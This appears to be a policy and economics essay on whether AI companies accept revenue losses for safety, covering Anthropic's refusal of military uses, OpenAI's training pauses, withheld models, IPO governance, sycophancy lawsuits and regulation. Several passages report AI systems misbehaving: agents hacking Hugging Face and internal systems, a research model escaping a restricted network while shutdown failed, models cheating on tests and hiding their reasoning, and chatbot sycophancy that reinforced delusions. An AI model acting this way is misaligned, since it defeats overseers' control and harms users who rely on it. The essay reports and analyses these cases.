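The AI companies' accord of September 2026 improves on the original Responsible Care by requiring outside auditors, but those auditors report to each company's own board. INPO's reports were also confidential, but rival chief executives and the insurer saw the grades, and the regulator heard about serious problems. A bad audit may have no consequences if rivals, insurers and regulators never learn of it.

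AI companies would also find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear utilities did. The utilities used similar technology and sold power in different areas, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineer inspect their plants. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn secrets worth a great deal to OpenAI. The Deepwater Horizon commission said oil companies faced the same problem and also feared antitrust lawsuits.

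The nuclear comparison fits catastrophic risks best. There are few leading AI companies, and a disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all. Sycophancy is more like Facebook's ranking of posts. Its victims are scattered, a lawsuit usually names one company, and users put off by one chatbot can switch to a rival, which may even end up better off.

Chatbots also lack the public data that exposed Responsible Care. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the government had required factories to report their emissions since 1987. Outsiders can measure how often a chatbot flatters a test user, but the companies hold the records of what happens to real users over months of conversation.

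## When have AI companies accepted a commercial loss for safety, and why?

The nuclear industry and Facebook offer no clear example of a company that knowingly gave up money for safety. AI companies provided several possible examples in 2026. In the most convincing one, the government punished the company for its restraint.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The US government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a federal district court ruled in August that the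 government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic stood to lose its federal customers and perhaps some private ones. It warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company's owners, including the founders and any staff who hold shares, bear that loss.

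Anthropic could afford the loss. Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Losing a hypothetical $500 million a year in federal work would have reduced that revenue by less than 1%.

Still, the argument's three premises were true. The limits reduced sales, most of the people they protected were not customers, and no law required them. Anthropic kept the limits despite intense outside pressure to drop them, which is strong evidence against the claim that firms never accept a safety measure that reduces revenue.

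The founders' convictions explain the refusal more simply than profit does. Anthropic may have benefited from refusing, since it presents itself as the careful AI company and giving way could have damaged its standing with staff and with customers who share its concerns. But profit alone explains the refusal only if Anthropic expected this benefit to outweigh losing the whole federal government as a customer. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a rival, the refusal protects fewer people, but Anthropic's loss is no smaller.

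### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced that pause on 18 August.

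OpenAI said it paused AI training because its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and because it had found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level, and that it had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

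OpenAI kept a promise that had become expensive. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most about five hours of OpenAI's revenue. The new monitoring costs more because, for as long as OpenAI keeps it, it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

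The largest cost may come from delaying later products. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, when it reached $6.7 billion. At that pace, revenue grows by about 2.5% in two weeks, so if the pause delayed all of OpenAI's growth by two weeks, the company would lose about $170 million a quarter. The loss would be smaller if growth depended mostly on finished models, and larger if the hold on the largest run delayed products by months. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect more distant ones. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, so the immediate damage can't have been severe.

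The timing counts against the claim that firms drop safety measures when rivals pull ahead. 刘 notes that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time. The company's quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. In October 2025, OpenAI had responded to similar pressure by setting a target for daily users.

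But OpenAI was also under pressure to act. The hack was already public, and prominent safety experts had signed a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it cited the hack in its announcement as one of two developments behind them. It also had a selfish reason to act, since its agents had breached its own internal systems during testing. 刘 quotes some sceptics who suggested that AI companies could blame safety for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was doing this.

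The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

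OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had tested its fixes. It also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming work on the model that had escaped, which meant discarding some of the computing already done. By then the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI had just disclosed several other incidents. Both pauses therefore fit the claim that firms wait until something has gone wrong before they adopt costly measures. OpenAI's response to the evidence about Astra is a partial exception, because the company acted on a warning about what the model might be able to do.

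### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also decline to release a model it has already paid to train. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some employees think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

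Staff who knew the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their fears are easy to understand. Training rewards models for passing tests, so more capable models become better at cheating on them. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it.

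In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a training run it had delayed to improve security.

Withholding a model costs a company less than it appears to, because the company gives up sales but can still use the model internally. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research. A withheld model can therefore help build the next product, and it may be more valuable to the company if rivals can't use it.

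Withholding a model also protects the public less than it might expect. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders may also gain access to a withheld model. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, on the day the model was announced.

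A company can also release a model but limit what it can do. According to 虎嗅's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), an Anthropic employee acknowledged that the company had restricted some of Fable 5.2's abilities during training. The restrictions covered designing new AI architectures and writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run faster, and they held the model at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. With an earlier model, Fable 5, Anthropic had interfered with such work in a way users couldn't see. It disclosed this interference in the model's documentation and withdrew it in June.

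This measure makes the product worse for paying customers, and some were furious. One developer complained that an image model trained for 24,000 steps with Claude's code did worse than one trained for 4,000 steps after Google's Gemini rewrote the code. The developer blamed Claude for ignoring instructions, but the complaint doesn't establish that the safety restrictions were the cause. Huxiu (虎嗅) also raises the possibility that Claude learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

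Anthropic may have lost customers over the restrictions, which no law appears to have required. But the customers who most want help with AI research include Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic's own researchers have stronger models than its customers do. The restrictions may slow a dangerous kind of progress, but they may also protect Anthropic's lead.

### Opening the doors to evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove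 confidential information and ask for a delay.

Admitting evaluators mostly takes staff time and poses some risk to trade secrets. It threatens revenue only if they find something that alarms customers or regulators. A careful company has less to fear from this than a careless one, so admitting them is a mildly encouraging sign. OpenAI's choice of Transluce is more encouraging, because Transluce had reported in September that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the report.

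By then, both companies were under heavy pressure from their own incidents and from each other. They also stood to gain public trust and to learn whether a rival was keeping its word. So even if the evaluators prove useful, they are weak evidence that companies will sacrifice revenue.

### Customers who pay for accuracy

A company needs less conviction to show restraint if its customers reward it for doing so. Business customers may reward a company for making its models less sycophantic, since an employer who pays for Claude cares more about getting working code than about pleasing its programmers.

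Anthropic relies heavily on business customers. InterCapital, an investment firm, counted more than 300,000 of them, including over 1,000 that spent more than $1 million a year, and listed software engineering as their main use of Claude. If each of OpenAI's 100 million paying users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, or roughly half of its revenue. The real share is uncertain because some pay less and others have accounts through an employer.

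Suppose a less flattering model loses a company 2% of its consumer revenue but gains it 1% of its business revenue. If businesses provide a share b of the total, revenue changes by

b × 1% − (1 − b) × 2%

A company gains from the change when more than two thirds of its revenue comes from businesses. One that earns 80% of its revenue from businesses gains 0.4%, so it would make the change even if it had no concern for safety. One that earns half its revenue from businesses loses 0.5%.

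The incentive disappears if the company can sell a frank model to businesses and a flattering one to everyone else. OpenAI already offers different models to different customers. For example, it retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. Business revenue therefore leads to a franker consumer chatbot only if the company finds it cheaper or more attractive to give both groups the same model.

The Meta researchers found low rates of unwarranted agreement in some Claude models, which is consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, before it launched Claude, so its business customers can't be the whole reason.

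Business customers also don't reward every kind of safety. The developers who complained about Fable 5.2 were using Claude for work, and the Pentagon was a large organisation that wanted fewer limits. Businesses will pay for a model that tells them the truth about their own code, but they have much less reason to pay for one that prevents them from harming other people.

### Staff who leave or speak out

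AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. Coxon thought the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. This is close to what the two-firm game predicts. It also suggests that a company with good intentions can still lose employees who joined because of those intentions.

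Amodei published the first plan to slow AI development within days of the resignation. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the plan, and Amodei had other reasons to write it, including the summer's hacks. But a resignation in the months before a stock-market listing gets more attention than an internal memo, and executives have good reason to prevent more resignations.

Staff pressure for safety depends on who works at the company. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relays a report that Amodei worried that new employees weren't joining for Anthropic's mission. As a company grows, it hires more people who want a good salary and valuable shares, and they may resist a delay that lowers the share price. If the most worried employees resign first, fewer people remain to argue for caution, and management faces less pressure.

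### What Anthropic told investors

Companies can also write their mission into their legal structure. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, so although it is for-profit, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

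The adoption rule can include such a duty. Suppose a company gives weight w to harm that it doesn't bear itself. It then adopts a measure if

sH + w(1 − s)H > c + k

The hypothetical company from the adoption rule bears 10% of $1 billion in harm and would lose $400 million by preventing it. If it gives harm to others a weight of w, it now adopts the measure when 100 + 900w is greater than 400, so w must be more than a third. A duty to balance these interests allows directors to choose a weight that high but doesn't require it, since directors who chose 10% could also say they had balanced the interests.

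The choice of weight therefore depends on who controls the company. Anthropic has divided control among several groups:

| Group | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; its trustees are meant to have no financial stake |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the other board seats |
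| Employees, excluding founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Public investors | One vote per share within the remaining 49.9% |

The founders' share carries no right to profits, although the founders can also own ordinary shares. It prevents outside investors from outvoting the founders in a general stockholder vote, even if every investor wants faster growth. This fixes a weakness that critics had identified before the filing. Fortune (2026) described a paper that had called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors held a "kill switch".

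The trust is less secure against the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thought the trust looked like a competent governance body rather than one focused on AI safety. The arrangement protects the mission from investors as long as the founders believe in that mission, but offers less protection if they change their minds.

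Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies developed it without appropriate safeguards. It also admitted that its existing safeguards "are incomplete", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

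Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. It would accept embedded evaluators, but regarded the rest of Amodei's plan as pointless unless the whole industry took part. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. Yet Anthropic later disclosed that it had delayed its next main training run without waiting for other companies to do the same. Promising investors less restraint than it showed was sensible, since shareholders could sue over a broken promise, but it leaves outsiders with no commitment to hold the company to.

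### The critics' case

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and raced to build the technology it warned about. The economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig signed it. So did Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the AI company Extropic.

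The charge about pledges is well founded, since in February Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. The charge about branding is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic lost customers because of its position on safety. A company that wanted only a reputation for safety could have looked for quieter and cheaper ways to earn it.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Soares (So8res, 2026), makes a more demanding argument. AI executives say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that justifies taking part, but argues that it obliges them to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By this standard, a refused contract or a six-week delay is not enough. Soares also accuses Amodei of playing down the danger. Asked on television whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei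 responded that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, an account that Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticised the company's prospectus for covering harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. In terms of the adoption rule, the prospectus covers sH but not the rest of H. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures describe effort rather than results. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harms to workers and others outside the company. This would make it easier to detect if Anthropic gave those harms little weight, though it wouldn't force the company to give them any particular weight.

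In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between Anthropic and its critics. He credits the company with bold stands, some "at substantial cost", and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate. The evidence supports both the praise and the criticism. Anthropic has accepted losses that a purely profit-minded firm would probably have avoided, but it decides for itself which losses to accept and can stop accepting them at any time.

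### What a stock-market listing changes

Going public could weaken a company's restraint by exposing it to impatient investors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the possibility that Anthropic would have to choose between its shareholders and its mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public-benefit duty. The founders' share prevents investors from voting the founders out, but investors can still sell their shares.

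The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. If a safety measure led investors to expect slightly slower growth and the shares fell by 1%, shareholders would lose about $17.5 billion, more than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

A high valuation also gives a company more to lose from a disaster. Shavell's point about injurers who can't pay applies less to a firm worth $1.75 trillion than to one worth $1 billion. If a catastrophe would make Anthropic's shares worthless, a precaution that lowered the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1.75 billion to shareholders. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover such an event, so the company can't count on insurance. This incentive doesn't apply to sycophancy,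 which harms people a little at a time and is unlikely to bankrupt a company.

Listing on a stock exchange also changes what a company can safely say. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and was even good marketing, but that statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. That liability should make the company's warnings more trustworthy, but it could also make them rarer, because Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

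Raising money can give a company time to pause. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and its operations generated cash in the first half of 2026, so it could survive a pause without asking investors for help. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, or about 12 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, so a long pause would be far more expensive than it appears from its cash alone.

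OpenAI has not yet faced the same test. When it goes public as planned, it will have larger losses than Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation that is supposed to guard its mission. One of Fortune's interviewees predicted that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to loosen the terms they agreed to in October 2025 if its nonprofit structure made it hard to get a reasonable price for its shares.

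## What can law and outside oversight change?

State attorneys general can sue OpenAI as well as hold it to the terms of its nonprofit, and nine had sued by mid-October 2026. In the adoption rule, a lawsuit raises s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. A regulation instead makes refusing a measure expensive for every competitor at once.

### Suits by users and their families

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning and carrying out his suicide (Fortune, 2025). Two advocacy groups filed seven more suits in California that November. One of the groups, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), said that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to release without proper testing. Sycophancy is a main issue in these cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability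 Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, in which one judge handles the evidence and legal questions the cases share. The proceeding began in early 2026 with about a dozen suits. By 1 December it had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son killed himself in April, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

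A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages no matter how careful it was. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If it is right, strict liability would not apply, and the families would have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

Negligence law could in theory be enough to make companies adopt these measures, but carelessness is hard to prove because the company holds most of the evidence about what it tested and knew. A court would compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. By that test, the hypothetical company that refused to give up $400 million to prevent $1 billion of harm would look careless. If it had to pay for all of that harm, adopting the measure would have cost it less.

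A widow sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Private suits are a modest financial threat to a company this large. If all 33 succeeded and each cost OpenAI $10 million, the total of $330 million would be less than three days of its revenue. The suits could still matter a great deal if they reveal internal documents or establish that a chatbot is legally a product, since either would make later cases easier to win.

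### The states

In December 2025 a group of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and warned that they might already violate state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by mid-January, many of which had appeared in the Georgetown Law memo a month earlier. They also asked for a warning that stays on the screen where the user types, which could annoy more people than it protects.

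After sending letters, the states began to sue. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that tens of thousands of its users were under 13.

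On 12 June, 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that the subpoena covered advertising, engagement and retention, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy by name. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively". A subpoena is not an accusation, but this one covers the evidence that outsiders most lack, which could include how much the flattering version called HH raised daily use. With such figures, the states could establish whether the company knew what it gained from flattery and what it did with that knowledge.

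Eight states filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages, but because they sued separately, nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims. The states mainly allege that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They cite its sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users into using it more and depending on it. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

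OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. A deception case has an advantage over a wrongful-death case because the states mainly have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states can also seek much more money. A settlement the size of Meta's $17 billion would cost OpenAI about a third of a year's revenue.

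### What the lawsuits have changed

Since the first suits, OpenAI has tightened ChatGPT's handling of mental health conversations and retired GPT-4o. Journalists and researchers were also pressing OpenAI over the same harms, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations.

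The changes are what we would expect from liability, because OpenAI became strictest in the conversations most likely to lead to lawsuits. People who make a bad investment because a chatbot flattered them will seldom sue, since the loss is usually too small to interest a lawyer and too hard to trace to the chatbot.

Suppose $200 million of the $1 billion of harm in the adoption example comes from severe crises and the other $800 million from ordinary bad advice. If courts make the company pay for 80% of the crisis harm and none of the harm from bad advice, s is 16%. The company adopts the broad measure only if s reaches 40%, so it would do better to build a narrow safeguard for people in crisis and leave the flattery in place.

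### Rules for everyone

A rule can cover harm that nobody sues over, and it removes the disadvantage of acting first. In the first two-firm game, each company made 3 more by flattering its users, whatever its rival did. If the law imposed an expected fine of more than 3, each would do better by curbing sycophancy, and both would make 10 instead of 8. The actual fine has to be larger if the regulator misses violations, and must exceed 12 if the chance of detection is one in four.

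A company can sincerely support a law requiring something that it wouldn't do alone. Rubio-Licht reported in September that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make leading developers embed outside evaluators. OpenAI had just agreed to admit evaluators, so the bill would mainly have imposed the same burden on its rivals.

The laws already on the books ask for less than the game requires. The table sets out the main ones.

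| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Does it cover sycophancy? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal users; known minors get regular reminders to take a break | Only some of its worst results | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
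| New York RAISE Act | January 2027, as amended | Similar to SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Perhaps, in severe cases | Up to 7% of worldwide revenue |
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable general models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Only as part of large-scale manipulation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

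Amendments agreed when the governor signed the RAISE Act delayed its start to 1 January 2027, although the Hoover Institution (2026) counts it among the laws that took effect in 2026.

The most relevant law, SB 243, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that may cover ChatGPT. Operators must publish how they respond to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default send reminders at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. An early draft also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use through methods such as unpredictable rewards. Legislators removed that clause, which was the one most likely to reduce engagement.

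What remains is cheap, and OpenAI had started its own break reminders two months before the governor signed the law.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm from flattery is spread across millions of separate conversations, so a company could comply fully with the law without limiting how sycophantic its chatbot is.

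For catastrophic risks, though, the law turns a voluntary framework into one the state can enforce. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 wasn't purely voluntary, because OpenAI had promised in its framework to stop development at the "Critical" level, and California had required it to follow that framework since January. The $1 million penalty is unlikely to have been decisive, since OpenAI earns that much in about ten minutes.

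SB 53 also lets each company decide what goes in its framework, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

European fines are large enough to change a company's decision. Curbing sycophancy would have left the invented company $300 million worse off. A fine of 7% of its revenue would be $1.4 billion, so a 22% chance of paying it would outweigh that loss. But the European ban covers only manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It wouldn't cover praise for a mediocre essay, though it might cover a chatbot that talks someone out of taking medication.

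The EU imposes broader duties on companies that make the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, but the term refers to manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. There is little evidence so far that any of these laws has made a company give up users.

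### An industry body with legal powers

Legislators write rules slowly and know less about AI than the companies do. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes letting the industry write the rules and the government enforce them. The proposal is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join to trade securities for the public. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

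Congress would create a similar supervising agency for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, which most leading companies already belong to, would become the industry body, and every developer above a certain size would have to join. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them later. Larger changes would need public comment and approval within months.

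Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The company would have to run further tests before release and fix the problem if the results were poor. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. No member would lose customers to a less careful rival, because all would face the same rule. An act of Congress would protect members from antitrust suits.

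The design follows an approach that worked in the nuclear industry, where a regulator backed expert inspectors. It also addresses a limit of lawsuits, since a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe.

The industry took up the idea in the summer of 2026. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) set out Google's version, a federally overseen body that would set standards and verify audits. But the audits would be voluntary, so the plan lacks the compulsion that solves the collective-action problem. On 14 July Hassabis called for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). According to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. The White House accord of September did not create such a body.

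Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued all year against relying on the industry. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote of the Trump administration's policy framework. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the September accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. In an essay for Brookings, he called Hassabis's proposal for standards "obviously self-serving" but thought governments could use it, provided the standards also covered how the companies treat the public. He wanted governments to monitor and enforce compliance.

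FINRA's record gives the sceptics some support. Fortune (2026) reported on an analysis of public records that found at least 13 brokerages FINRA should have labelled as problem firms, given their client complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms. Thomas replies that any regulator can fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, and that companies already shape AI policy by lobbying in private. A dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, though each would have far more political influence.

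Private regulation also raises a constitutional problem, because American courts limit how far Congress can delegate public power to a private body. The Cato Institute points to litigation over a similar authority for horse racing. It warns that Congress can't simply copy FINRA, because writing rules, inspecting companies and punishing them raise different legal questions. Thomas would partly answer this objection by giving the supervising agency final authority over rules and penalties.

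The proposal would not cover sycophancy, because Thomas restricts the body to catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Its scope would have to be extended to everyday harm, and its members would have little reason to ask for that.

### Writing sycophancy into law

A rule against sycophancy has to define it. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. Most accepted that a chatbot is sycophantic when it defers to the user's opinions, even subtly through selective framing. When the chatbot was responding to the user as a person, they reliably recognised only open flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, and were divided over gentle criticism and a reassuring tone.

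Researchers also measure sycophancy inconsistently. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered chatbots that openly abandon a correct answer, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's supposed abilities. Among the models covered, Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic on one standard test and the least on another. If a law required only "a test for sycophancy", each company could choose a test that its model passes.

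The definition in the attorneys general's letter is very broad. It covers a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by validating doubts or reinforcing negative emotions in unintended ways. A chatbot that supports someone's well-founded doubts about an abusive partner could appear to meet that definition.

The economists Cheng and Reshidi have a more exact definition, under which an answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's opinion than the AI's own assessment is. This definition is hard for regulators to apply because they can't see the AI's own assessment.

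A regulator could get around this by asking the AI the same question twice, with opposite hints. Suppose it asks how much of $100 to put into shares. If the AI recommends $65 to someone who favours $80 and $35 to someone who favours $20, the regulator can tell from the $30 gap that the hint moved the answer, without knowing the right amount. The permitted gap shouldn't be zero, since a user's opinion sometimes contains real information. Companies would learn to pass any fixed test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the questions. Thomas's industry body could make minor updates like these quickly.

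This test would miss undeserved praise and much else, but it would catch deference to the user's opinions, the behavior that the experts agree on and that influenced decisions most in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The law also often works with loose terms. No statute lists every form of negligence, and the states that sued OpenAI in October don't need to define sycophancy to argue that the company misled people about safety.

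### Small companies and unregulated models

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million, but only 0.02% for one that brings in $50 billion. SB 53 deals with this by applying its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Thomas adds that the most advanced models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of compliance would keep out few competitors.

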